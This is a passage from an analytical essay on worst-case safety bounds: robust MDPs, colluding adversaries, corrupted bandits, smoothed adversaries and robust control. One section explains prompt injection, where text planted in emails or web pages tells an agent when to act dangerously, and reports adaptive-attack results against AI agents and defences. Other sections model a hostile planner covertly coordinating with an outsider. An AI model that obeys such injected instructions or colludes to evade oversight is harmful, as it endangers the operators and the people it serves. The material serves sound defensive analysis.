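One of Grand-Clément's examples, restated for a plant, shows the difference. The operator sends each batch through pump A or pump B. Exactly one pump is faulty, and it spoils every batch that goes through it. Under state-action rectangularity, nature can choose the worst case for each pump separately, so every batch spoils in the worst case even though one pump works. Under state rectangularity, nature has to choose the faulty pump before the operator tosses a coin to pick one, so the operator saves half the batches.

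State rectangularity is therefore less pessimistic, and Ho and colleagues say it typically leads to better strategies when the set comes from data. But the best strategy may have to randomise, whereas a state-action rectangular set always has a best strategy that is deterministic.

Both versions can be too pessimistic when one hidden cause governs several states. Suppose half the hours are hot and half are cold, and the backup's failure rate in each kind of hour lies between 0.5% and 3%. Both rates depend on the coolant mix, and changing the mix lowers one rate and raises the other by the same amount, so they always add up to 3.5%. A rectangular set leaves out this link and allows a rate of 3% in both kinds of hour, so a planner that sees the backup causes harm in up to 95.2% of runs. The worst combination the coolant allows is 3% in one kind of hour and 0.5% in the other, which gives 83.0%.

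A hidden cause makes the rectangular bound pessimistic only when it prevents the worst values for different states from occurring at once. If a bad coolant raised both rates together, up to 3% each, the bound would be exact.

Without rectangularity, however, working backwards one state at a time can fail to find the best action. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one unknown number p controls the transitions out of two states. The worst case is p = 1 for the first state and p = 0 for the second, but p must have the same value in both. The best action in the second state therefore depends on how likely the process was to start in the first.

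### Static and time-varying nature

In the basic robust MDP, nature picks the probabilities once, before the first step, so a decision-maker who can adapt may learn them. If one of two pumps stays faulty for all ten batches, the operator can try one at random, see whether the batch spoils, and use the working pump from then on, which saves 9.5 batches on average. If nature can pick a new faulty pump for each batch, the operator learns nothing from past batches and saves five on average.

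| When nature picks the faulty pump | Good batches out of ten, on average |
| --- | --- |
| Once, before the first batch | 9.5 |
| Before each batch, without seeing the operator's choice | 5 |
| Before each batch, after seeing the operator's choice | 0 |

Grand-Clément proves that the last two rows hold in general. If nature picks new probabilities at each step after seeing the state and the action, the result is the same as with the smallest state-action rectangular set that contains U. If nature sees the state but not the action, the result is the same as with the smallest state rectangular set that contains U. In both cases some best strategy is fixed, meaning it depends only on the current state, so learning doesn't help.

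Time-varying nature is easier to analyse than static nature because the analyst doesn't have to work out what anyone could learn. A bound for time-varying probabilities also covers constant ones, so an analyst who cannot tell which applies can use the rectangular calculation and accept a somewhat pessimistic bound.

The benefit of learning can also disappear when nature is static. Suppose each pump might instead spoil half its batches at random. The operator then learns nothing useful by trying them, because both are equally good, and the worst case is again five good batches out of ten. Adding this possibility fills the gap between "A is faulty" and "B is faulty" and makes the set convex. For convex sets that are state rectangular, some fixed strategy is always best.

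If nature has to pick new probabilities before it sees the current state, and the set isn't state rectangular, nature may also gain from varying its choice. Suppose a device has two positions and earns 1 whenever it stays put. Nature can send it to position 1 from anywhere, send it to position 2 from anywhere, or use a fixed mixture of the two. By alternating between the positions, nature makes the device move every time and earn nothing, whereas under any constant choice the device earns at least ½ per step in the long run.

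### Probabilities that change every hour or persist

Sometimes the analyst has a probability distribution over the unknown probabilities. Suppose the backup's failure rate is 0.5% with probability 80% and 3% with probability 20%, which averages to 1%. Whether the analyst can use this average depends on how long the failure rate stays fixed before it is drawn again.

If chance picks a new rate independently every hour and nobody sees it, only the average rate matters. The backup is down in any given hour with probability 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%, independently of other hours, so a planner that sees the backup causes harm in 63.4% of runs, as before. If chance picks the rate once for the whole run, the probability of harm is the weighted average for the two rates, 0.8 × 39.4% + 0.2 × 95.2% = 50.6%.

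Using the average overstated the risk here, but it can also understate the risk when a component can learn. Suppose the planner can attack one of two tanks, once, and exactly one of the tanks has a working backup. Each backup works with probability ½ in every hour, whether a coin toss picks the working one every hour or only once, at the start of the run. If the coin is tossed every hour, the planner succeeds half the time, however long it watches. But if it is tossed only once, a planner that can read the error log for the first hour succeeds every time.

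The result about averages extends to distributionally robust MDPs, in which nature picks the distribution from a set. Grand-Clément shows that the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains the possible averages, provided that the draws are new and independent at every step and separate for each state, and that the possible averages form a closed, convex set. For example, if an operator knows only that the hourly failure rate averages at most 1.5%, the bound for a planner that sees the backup is 1 − 0.985^100, or 77.9%, regardless of the rest of the distribution.

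The reduction also requires that nobody observes the draws. In the earlier example with hot hours, each backup's failure rate also averaged 1%, but a planner with a thermometer who faced a single backup could wait for a hot hour and cause harm with probability 5.5%.

Persistent draws are much harder to handle. Even with two candidate sets of probabilities, finding the strategy with the best average result is intractable in general, and so is finding the one with the best worst-case result. The decision-maker has to balance doing well now against learning which candidate is true, and the right action can depend on everything that has happened so far.

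### How much learning is worth

Grand-Clément quantifies the value of learning with a small example. There are two states, and the next state is the first one with an unknown but constant probability p, whatever the current state and action. In each period the decision-maker bets on staying in the current state or on moving to the other. The reward is 0 for a correct bet on staying, 1 for a correct bet on moving, and −1 for any wrong bet.

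The best fixed strategy bets on staying with probability ⅔. In the first state, its expected reward is

⅔ × (−(1 − p)) + ⅓ × ((1 − p) − p) = −⅓,

and the same calculation for the second state also gives −⅓. The strategy loses a third of a unit per period whatever p is.

A strategy that learns can do better with a single observation. It plays the fixed strategy for two periods and notes which state came up after the first. From then on it bets that this state will always come next. If it has settled on the first state, its average reward is −(1 − p)² per period, and if on the second, −p². It settles on the first with probability p, so the long-run average is

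−p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p),

which is never worse than −¼. A strategy that kept refining its estimate of p could do better still. Someone who knew p exactly would lose at most 1/9 per period, when p is ⅓ or ⅔.

These results depend on p staying constant. If nature can produce the first state once and then set p to 0, the strategy that learned from one observation loses one unit in every later period, three times as much as the fixed strategy.

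The example also depends on rewards that vary with the next state. In an ordinary MDP, an analyst can replace such rewards with their averages. In a robust MDP, those averages depend on the unknown probabilities, so the replacement can change the problem. If the rewards in the example depended only on the current state and action, a fixed strategy would be best.

### Why general sets are hard

For a general uncertainty set, even finding the worst case for one given strategy is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. The proof in Grand-Clément's notes starts from the well-known problem of deciding whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to the start.

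The puzzle becomes a robust MDP if each of the n points is a state and every visit to the starting point gives a reward of 1. The decision-maker has only one action. Nature picks the probability of moving along each link, subject to the condition that the probabilities of entering each state add up to 1. This condition ties the states together, so the set of allowed probabilities isn't rectangular. Nature minimizes the total reward by keeping the process away from the starting point for as long as possible. Under the condition, the average time between visits is at most n steps, so the total reward is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). Nature can reach that minimum only if every trip takes exactly n steps, which requires a route that solves the puzzle. A fast way to find the worst case would therefore also solve the puzzle.

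Finding the worst case can be NP-hard even when every state and action has the same distribution over next states, as in the betting example. By contrast, Ho and colleagues solve several common kinds of state-rectangular problems orders of magnitude faster than commercial software, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than an ordinary MDP. They also cite a 2024 result that the two rectangular forms are essentially the only ones for which working backwards is valid without restrictions on the rewards.

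### One budget for all the errors

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta et al., 2025) studies sets that put a single limit on the total deviation from the estimated probabilities. With Euclidean distance, such a set is a ball around the estimate, and a rectangular set that contains it is more like a cube. The corners of the cube are environments in which every estimate is wrong by the maximum amount at once, which is very unlikely if the errors have separate causes. The ball fills 79% of the enclosing square in two dimensions, 52% of the cube in three and 0.25% in ten.

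These volumes exaggerate how pessimistic the cube is, because a bound depends on the worst point in the set, not on the set's volume. If harm is proportional to the sum of n errors, the worst corner of the cube is √n times as bad as the worst point of the ball. With 100 uncertain probabilities, that is a factor of ten, which is still large for a safety claim.

Kumar and colleagues point out that the usual hardness proof needs sets with many flat faces, so it doesn't carry over to these balls. To find the worst case for a given strategy, they treat the ball as a union of infinitely many boxes, one for each way b of dividing the budget among the states and actions. Within a box, nature's best move is to shift the probabilities in one common direction k, by more where it has spent more of the budget. The reward lost to nature is then the maximum, over b and k, of

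γ × (k·v) × (d·b) / (1 + γ k·w).

Here k·v is how much the shift lowers the value of the next state, and d·b is how often the process visits the places where nature used its budget. The denominator corrects for the shift's effect on later visits, where w is how much of the budget the process will encounter from each state onwards. Everything except b and k comes from the estimated probabilities.

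This is a promising way to include dependence between states, but it falls short of a proof that these problems are easy. It also requires a budget small enough that no probability in the set is negative. That rules out models in which the estimated probability of some transition is zero, and it is awkward for rare failures, since a rate of 1% could vary by at most one percentage point. The plant's range of 0.5% to 3% around an estimate of 1% would already be too wide. (Other models cap how many times nature can deviate, or charge it for deviating.)

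### Best-effort strategies

Another recent approach keeps the worst-case guarantee and tries to avoid unnecessary losses in ordinary conditions. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone flying in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't respond to the drone's strategy, so planning only for the worst wind can be too cautious. It can also rank several strategies equally even though some are clearly better.

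In their simplest example, the first of two states gives no reward and the second gives a reward of 1 per step. Action A moves the process from the first state to the second with probability x, and action B does so with probability 2x, where x is unknown and lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case x is 0, so the process never leaves the first state and no strategy gets any reward. Standard robust optimisation therefore ranks A and B equally, although B is better for every other value of x.

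Abate and colleagues say that one strategy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well for every set of probabilities in U and better for at least one. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy strictly dominates. They prove that a strategy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case always exists for state rectangular sets. Finding one takes little more computation than the standard method. In the example, this strategy always picks B.

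The bound on harm stays the same, so an operator can adopt such a strategy without redoing the safety claim. But the rule only applies to choices between strategies that are exactly tied in the worst case. With one hour left, servicing the worn machine earns nothing, while running it earns $7,000 on average if the accident rate is 1% and loses $5,000 on average if the rate is 5%. The operator has to service the machine even if the 5% rate is very unlikely.

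## Environments that contain an opponent

In the example so far, only chance takes the plant's backup down. The fifth premise is that nobody else is working against the system. Suppose instead that an outsider, such as a saboteur or a hacker, can disable the backup for one hour of each 100-hour run. This raises the backup's expected downtime from 1 hour per run to 1.99 hours. The added risk depends on what the outsider and the planner know about each other. If the planner cannot see the backup, the probability of harm could rise from 1% to 1.99%, or to 100%.

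### An outsider who attacks alone

If the planner is merely fallible, the outsider can cause harm only when the planner makes a mistake. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous move in one run out of 1,000, at a random hour. An outsider who has to guess the hour raises the probability of harm from 0.001% to about 0.002%. The probability rises to 0.1% if the outsider can read the planner's commands before they take effect, because the outsider can then disable the backup at the right moment and every mistake does harm.

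The bound holds for every planner, but only if the backup fails by chance, so it does not cover outsiders who can make the backup fail. An operator who has already assumed the worst of the planner might miss this, because both figures are below the 1% that the split allows.

### An outsider and a planner that coordinate

If the planner and the outsider have agreed on an hour in advance, harm is certain, even if the planner can't see the backup and the two can't communicate during the run. An outsider who can't touch the backup can still help by seeing the status light and messaging the planner. The probability of harm is then 63.4%, the same as if the planner saw the light itself.

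An analyst can treat the planner and the outsider as one stronger adversary. Suppose the planner observes x and chooses an action a, while the outsider observes y and chooses b. Acting separately, the planner can base a only on x, and the outsider can base b only on y. If they share everything, they can choose both actions knowing both x and y. They could still ignore the shared information, so the most harmful joint strategy does at least as much harm as any pair of separate ones. A bound on the harm from a single adversary with both parties' observations and actions therefore holds however they cooperate.

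*Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) notes that a coordinated team can count as one player because its members have identical goals. The single-adversary bound still holds for an outsider seeking a ransom and a planner acting to stay in operation, but it may be too pessimistic because their goals differ.

Partners may also be able to plan together before play but not communicate during it. In *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021), such partners draw a joint plan at random just before play starts, and each then follows their own part. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a single player who remembers at each turn only what the partner now acting has seen. Finding the best strategy for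 this player is NP-hard. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) points out that the problem becomes an ordinary two-player game if the partners can communicate enough during play. Assuming full communication is therefore the cautious choice and often the easier one to calculate.

The planner and the outsider can coordinate through the state of the plant without ever being in contact. If the planner can see whether the backup is working, it can wait until the backup is down, so the outsider only has to disable the backup at some point. Harm is then certain, and an investigator who searched for messages between the two would find none.

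### Two hostile parties who cannot coordinate

Now suppose that the planner cannot see the backup and has no contact with the outsider. If it picks its hour at random, it hits the disabled hour with probability 0.01. Otherwise, the backup may still be down by chance, so the probability of harm is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.99%.

This holds whichever hour the outsider picks. It also holds if the outsider picks at random and the planner does not. But if neither picks at random, they may choose the same hour without any contact, such as the first hour or midnight on New Year's Eve. A claim about every pair of strategies has to include these pairs, so the bound is still 100%. To claim 1.99%, an analyst needs evidence that at least one of the two chooses at random.

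The operator can supply the randomness instead by holding each command for a secret random delay of zero to nine hours. If the outsider cannot see when the command takes effect, even an agreed hour works only one time in ten, and the probability of harm falls from 100% to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9%.

Being unable to coordinate hurts the attackers more when the defender can respond to their strategies. Suppose there are no random faults and the operator can guard the backup for one hour, which stops the outsider during that hour. The operator knows the attackers' strategies but not the results of their coin tosses, so if the attackers always choose the same hour, the operator guards that hour and the attack fails.

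| What the attackers share | What they do | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A secret random draw | Both act in the same hour, drawn from all 100 | 99% |
| A plan, but no draw | Each tosses a coin to choose between the same two hours | 25% |
| Nothing | Each picks one of the 100 hours at random | 0.99% |

In the middle row, the operator guards one of the two hours, and there is a ¼ chance that both attackers pick the other. The attackers can't do better with any plan that uses separate coin tosses.

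Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, prove a general limit on how much a team gains from a shared draw. With two partners who each have m actions, the gain is at most a factor of m, and each further partner multiplies the limit by m. The gain at the plant can reach this limit. Suppose a second safeguard has to be offline for one hour, which the operator chooses, and harm requires the planner's move, the outsider's attack and this maintenance to fall in the same hour. The attackers then succeed with probability 1 in 100 if they share a draw, compared with 1 in 10,000 if they draw separately. To share a draw, they need only have exchanged a secret number, which they could do months earlier.

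### Inputs that an attacker writes

AI agents are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They often read web pages, emails and files that other people wrote. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in this material for the agent to follow. A test on typical web pages treats an agent's inputs as random draws, but an attacker chooses them.

Prompt injection also makes coordination easy, because the input is itself a message to the component. The component doesn't have to be hostile. If the plant's planner follows instructions it finds in emails, an email that tells it when to make the dangerous move works as well as a prior agreement.

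The split covers part of this problem. A bound that holds for every planner strategy also holds for a planner that obeys any instruction in an email, so the 1% still holds if the attacker can only write to the planner. It fails if the attacker also knows when the backup is down or can disable it. The all-random figure of 0.001% is much more fragile, because it assumes that the planner rarely makes a dangerous move, and a single email could make that assumption false.

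### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Many tests of agents use a fixed list of attacks. An attacker who can observe the agent and revise the attack usually succeeds much more often. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections that a browser agent had encountered on real websites, then tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks with attacks taken mostly from this collection. The original attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When an automated attacker could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

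Some of this increase could come from persistence alone, since the original attacks had only one attempt. Against GPT-5.5, the original attacks succeeded on 0.49% of tasks. If repeated attempts succeed independently, 64 attempts with the same attack would succeed on at most 27% of tasks. The adaptive attacker succeeded on 65.23%, so adaptation must account for most of that increase. The same calculation is inconclusive for Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, whose rate rose from 2.05% to 30.66%. The more serious attacks on Sonnet 5, which had to change something such as a file or an account, succeeded on 7.90% of tasks, compared with 40.57% for attacks that only had to change its answer.

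The agents tended to fail on the same tasks. The attacker succeeded against all seven on 27.73% of tasks, whereas the figure would have been about 12% if their failures had been independent. The attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 30.66% of tasks, so the other six agents all failed on about nine in ten of the tasks where Sonnet 5 failed.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) show in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* how much a test's result depends on the attacker's skill. They built 100 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make an agent take an unrelated action, and they switched off the protections outside the model. In their main comparison, three weaker attackers never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, in 150 attempts per scenario. An analyst who treated these results as random draws would have concluded, with 95%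 confidence, that at most 3% of such scenarios were vulnerable. A stronger attacker succeeded in 13% of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320.

Defences often look better against fixed attacks than against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested a defence that had let through 2% of the attacks in a standard benchmark, and an adaptive attacker succeeded 96% of the time. *AutoDojo* (2026) examined five defences that stopped nearly all fixed attacks on one model, and adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones against four of them. One of the four had blocked every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely beat, though on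 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable.

The defence that held up in *AutoDojo* was Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that Progent held up. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive ones 2.6%, though the adaptive attack was hand-written, so a stronger attacker might do better. In two of the three applications tested, the defence cut the agent's usefulness score by about half, and the defended runs needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. It makes sense that restricting actions works better than trying to recognise attacks, because the restrictions apply whatever text the agent has read.

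A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. *RAISED* (2026) presents a training-based defence and also tests it against an adaptive attack, which in most configurations never got the first success it needed to improve. The paper does not count this failure in the defence's favour and claims robustness only to fixed attacks. I think this is the right standard, although it leaves open what an adaptive attacker could do.

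### A contaminated share of the data

Fixed attacks understate the risk, but few systems can withstand an attacker with no limits. Researchers have therefore studied adversaries with limited power. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, trace their own work back to the statistician Peter Huber, who published a model of contaminated data in 1964. In Huber's model, each observation comes from the distribution

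(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution of interest, ε is the contaminated share and Q can be anything.

Contamination can move the average of the data by any amount the adversary chooses, even if ε is tiny. The median is much more stable. If P is normal and ε is 5%, contamination can shift the median by at most 0.07 standard deviations. It can shift the median without limit only if ε is at least 50%. Huber's main result was an estimator that works like an average for values near the centre but limits the influence of distant ones. For normal data with symmetric contamination, it has the smallest possible worst-case variance in large samples.

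This model assumes that contamination occurs at random, regardless of the true value. Suppose the plant's log shows the backup down in 1% of hours, and 2% of the entries are contaminated. If the contamination is random, the true failure rate is at most 0.01/0.98, or 1.02%. But an attacker who can read the log and choose which 2% of entries to change would erase failures, so the true rate could be as high as 3%. The bound for a blind planner would roughly triple, even though the share of bad data is the same.

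### A budget of corrupted rounds

Gupta and colleagues study bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of K options and sees only the reward of the one it chose, as when an operator tries out ten suppliers of spare parts. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the option that is best on average. If rewards are random, the regret of good algorithms grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T. Many such algorithms try every option a few times and then drop those that look bad. An adversary who falsifies a few early results can make them permanently drop the best option.

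Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, gave the adversary a budget C. In each round, chance draws a reward between 0 and 1 for every option, and the adversary may then change these rewards. The largest change in a round counts against the budget, so the changes over all rounds satisfy

Σ max over options of |changed reward − original reward| ≤ C.

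The adversary sees the current rewards and the learner's past choices, but not the current choice. That choice must stay hidden because, as Lykouris and colleagues point out, an adversary that can predict it can save its budget for rounds when the learner is about to pick the best option.

Their algorithm runs several learners side by side. The fast learners make most of the choices. The slow ones make few, so they encounter little of the corruption, and they can eliminate options for faster ones. The algorithm doesn't need to know C. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret is at most K × C × Σ(1/Δ) when C is at least 1, where Δ is how much worse an option is than the best one, and the sum covers every option except the best. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that an algorithm that does very well on purely random rewards cannot avoid regret that grows in proportion to C.

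Gupta and colleagues reduced the regret bound to about K × C + Σ(1/Δ). Their algorithm never permanently drops an option, and it bases each phase only on results from the phase before, so a false result has a limited effect. With ten suppliers, nine of which are 0.1 worse than the best, Σ(1/Δ) is 90. For a budget of 100, the older bound is 90,000 and the newer one is 1,090, again without constants and logarithms. Later papers extended the model to other learning problems, such as ranked lists of recommendations in *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025).

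### A cap on the number of deviations

In the robust MDPs of the previous section, an adversary could choose the worst probabilities at every step. Grand-Clément also describes a model called "lightning does not strike twice", in which the probabilities have known values by default and the adversary can change them at most k times. The analyst adds the number of past deviations to the state and then works backwards as usual.

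Suppose the machine from that section normally wears out with probability 10% per hour and, when run worn, has an accident with probability 1% per hour. A saboteur can act in at most one hour, raising either that hour's wear probability to as much as 30% or its accident probability to as much as 5%. With one hour left, the operator should service a worn machine if the saboteur has not yet acted, but run it if the saboteur has, because the accident risk is then only 1%.

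| Hours in which the saboteur can act | Value of a sound machine with three hours left |
| --- | --- |
| None | $29,123 |
| At most one | $27,969 |
| Any number | $24,900 |

The operator has to know whether the saboteur has acted, which Grand-Clément calls a significant departure from the usual model. If a worn machine runs for an hour without an accident, the operator learns almost nothing about whether the risk was 1% or 5%. The counter is realistic only if the saboteur's actions leave a trace, such as a broken seal.

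### Smoothed adversaries

Smoothed analysis limits an adversary's precision rather than the number of its actions. The adversary chooses an input, and random noise then changes it slightly. In a common formal version, the adversary chooses a probability distribution over inputs in each round, but no set of inputs can be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform draw. When σ = 1, the inputs are uniformly random, and as σ approaches 0, the adversary becomes unrestricted.

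A learning problem shows the effect. Suppose a filter has to learn the pressure above which a boiler is dangerous, on a scale from 0 to 1. In each round, it receives a pressure, predicts "safe" or "dangerous", and then receives the correct answer. It keeps track of the interval between the highest pressure known to be safe and the lowest known to be dangerous. The filter predicts "safe" for a new pressure in the lower half of this interval and "dangerous" for one in the upper half. Each mistake cuts the interval at least in half.

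An unrestricted adversary can always choose a pressure inside the interval and make the prediction wrong while some threshold still fits all the answers, so the filter can be wrong in every round. *Online Learning* (2011) expresses the contrast with two standard measures of difficulty. For thresholds, the VC dimension (for random data) is 1, while the Littlestone dimension (for worst-case sequences) is infinite.

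A smoothed adversary cannot aim precisely enough to keep this up. After k mistakes, the interval is at most 2⁻ᵏ wide, so the next pressure falls inside it with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ/σ. The expected number of mistakes in T rounds is therefore at most

k + T × 2⁻ᵏ/σ, for any k.

Choosing k close to log₂(T/σ) gives a bound of roughly log₂(T/σ) + 1.

| How the pressures arise | Expected mistakes in a million rounds |
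| --- | --- |
| At random (σ = 1) | Fewer than 21 |
| From a smoothed adversary (σ = 0.01) | Fewer than 28 |
| From an unrestricted adversary | Up to 1,000,000 |

The worst case is milder for real gauges because they have a finite number of settings. For thresholds on n possible values, the Littlestone dimension is log₂(n), as *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) notes, so a filter that reads a gauge with 1,024 settings would make at most ten mistakes. Smoothing matters more for complicated rules with many inputs. In *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020) proved error bounds for such rules that depend on the VC dimension, a second measure of complexity and the size of the perturbations, but not on the Littlestone dimension. According to *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized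 Linear Functions* (2022), some early proofs gave no algorithm or one that was too slow, and later work found efficient ones.

### Where a budget comes from

A limit on an attacker is easiest to justify when the operator enforces it. If each backup has its own key, an outsider who steals one key can disable only one backup. If the plant locks out a user after one failed login, the user can't keep guessing. Physical noise can justify a smoothed adversary, since an outsider who sets a valve by remote control can't make the valve more accurate than it is. Text has no such noise, because whoever writes a web page controls every character.

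An enforced limit can still miss part of what the attacker does. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, a cap of 150 attempts instead of 320 would have reduced the strongest attacker's success rate against Gemini 4 Argon from 34% to 13%. But an attacker who can buy access to the same model can practise on it and send the plant only the attack that worked. A limit also needs a time period. An outsider who has agreed on the hours with the planner causes harm in all 87 of the year's runs if able to disable the backup once per run, but is certain to cause harm in just one run if limited to one hour per year.

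Past attacks are weak evidence for a limit on future attacks. Chen and colleagues identified injections in 5.3% of about 1.1 million web pages, but automatic filters had selected those pages as suspicious, so the figure is a poor estimate for the web as a whole. Even an accurate figure would cover only past attacks, and attackers can write more pages if doing so becomes worthwhile.

A common objection to these models is that analysts often assume the budget C, picking a value that makes the theorem's result look acceptable. The bandit algorithms avoid part of this problem because they work without knowing C, and their regret rises gradually with it. An operator can then report the loss for each possible budget instead of defending one value.

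This works less well for safety, where one corrupted hour can be enough to cause harm. With a single backup, allowing one corrupted hour raises the bound from 1% to 100%. Spare backups make the increase more gradual. Suppose the backups fail independently, the planner cannot see them, and the outsider can disable some of them in an hour the two have agreed on. Harm then occurs only if all the other backups happen to be down.

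| Backups | None disabled | One disabled | Two disabled | Three disabled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 100% | – | – |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1% | 100% | – |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |

An operator with three backups can therefore keep the 1% bound if the outsider can disable at most two. (Common causes would make several of these figures worse.)

An analyst can also remove the limit and check whether the conclusion still holds. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, did this for a model of a five-computer network whose attacker could take destructive action at most twice. The defender could guarantee safety from 23,730 of the model's 150,000 states with the limit and from 20,526 without it. The network's starting state was still among the 20,526, so the conclusion that the network was defensible did not depend on the limit. The conclusion about the plant with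 three backups does depend on it. Without a limit, the bound is 100%, so the operator has to show what stops an outsider who has disabled two backups from disabling the third.

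## Robust control with noise and worst-case disturbances

Control engineers have combined random and hostile influences for decades. They usually limit the hostile ones by total energy instead of by the number of attacks. Their subject is feedback control, in which a controller repeatedly measures a system and corrects it, as a thermostat does with a room. Suppose x(t) is how far the plant's boiler is from its target temperature at step t, u(t) is the controller's correction, and w(t) is a disturbance, such as colder feed water. A simple model is

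x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where a is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step without a correction. In the examples below a = 1, so a deviation stays until something changes it. Each step costs x² + u², which penalises both deviations and large corrections. The controller's rule is u = −gx, where g is its gain.

### Average cost and worst-case cost

Linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control uses a linear model, treats the disturbance as random noise with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and minimises the average of a quadratic cost. An LQG controller generally also uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from noisy measurements. The boiler has an exact thermometer, so its controller doesn't need the filter.

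If the noise has mean zero and variance 1, the variance V of the deviation settles where V = (1 − g)²V + 1. The average cost per step is then

(1 + g²) / (1 − (1 − g)²).

This is lowest at g = 0.618, where it is 1.62.

H-infinity control treats the disturbance as an opponent's choice and limits its energy, the sum of w² over all steps. It is a game in which the controller minimises and the opponent maximises

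Σ(x² + u²) − γ²Σw².

If the controller can keep this at or below zero, starting from no deviation, then no disturbance causes a penalty of more than γ² per unit of its energy. The designer looks for the smallest γ² for which the controller can do this.

For gains between 0 and 1, the worst disturbance is a long, steady push. A constant push of w holds the deviation at w/g, so the cost per unit of energy approaches 1 + 1/g², which is 3.62 for the LQG controller. The H-infinity controller has g = 1 and cancels each deviation completely, which lowers this to 2, the minimum for any controller. But its average cost under random noise is also 2, 24% higher than with LQG. Noise seldom pushes the same way for long, so guarding against a steady push is mostly wasted effort when the disturbance is noise.

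### Doyle's counterexample

Engineers began using computers to find optimal controllers in the late 1950s and early 1960s, according to Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design*. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control became popular because it automated controller design, handled many inputs and outputs at once, and produced convenient formulas. Engineers used it for spacecraft and aircraft, for which they often had good models.

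A model error behaves differently from noise because its effect depends on what the system and the controller are doing. Suppose a is really 1.7 instead of 1. With the LQG gain, each deviation becomes 1.7 − 0.618 = 1.08 times as large in the next step, so it grows without limit. With the H-infinity gain it shrinks to 0.7 of its size. (The H-infinity controller isn't more tolerant of every error. If the heater is stronger than the model assumes, the LQG controller remains stable up to 3.2 times the assumed strength and the H-infinity controller only up to twice.)

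The boiler's controller acts in separate steps, which is why too strong a heater can make it unstable. This kind of design has wider guaranteed margins when the controller acts continuously and can measure the whole state exactly. Bernhardsson and Åström give the standard result that the system then remains stable if the actuator's effect falls to as little as half its assumed strength or rises by any amount. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose abstract reads in full "There are none," shows that the design has no guaranteed margins when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state.

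Doyle's example has a state made up of two numbers, of which the controller measures only the first, with noise. Let m be the actuator's true strength divided by its assumed strength. The system can be stable only if

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df),

where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + s). Here q is how heavily the designer penalises deviations and s is the assumed strength of the noise that drives the system. If both are 60, then f and d are both 10, and m has to lie between 0.92 and 1.01. An actuator just over 1% stronger than expected therefore makes the system unstable. As q and s grow, the allowed range shrinks towards the single value m = 1.

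The example proves that no margin holds for all LQG designs, but a particular design may still have good margins, and Doyle advised testing each one. The system in the example can be controlled robustly, since an ordinary industrial (PID) controller for it can tolerate any increase in actuator strength and a fall to about a third. An LQG designer can also recover most of the margin by assuming that very strong noise enters only through the actuator. The designer is then using the noise to allow for errors in the model, and it no longer describes the real disturbances.

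### Noise and an adversary together

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, study systems that face both influences at once. For the boiler, this adds an adversary's push v(t) to the noise:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t) + v(t).

Their controller minimises the average, over the noise, of the highest cost that an adversary with limited energy can cause. At each step, the adversary sees the noise up to and including that step before it chooses its disturbance. The table gives the results for the boiler when the adversary has as much energy as the noise.

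| Controller | Noise only, average cost per step | Adversary only, highest cost per unit of energy | Both, average cost per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LQG, g = 0.62 | 1.62 | 3.62 | 7.58 |
| Mixed, g = 0.77 | 1.68 | 2.69 | 7.10 |
| H-infinity, g = 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |

Each controller is the best of the three in the case it was designed for. The mixed controller performs only 4% worse than LQG under pure noise.

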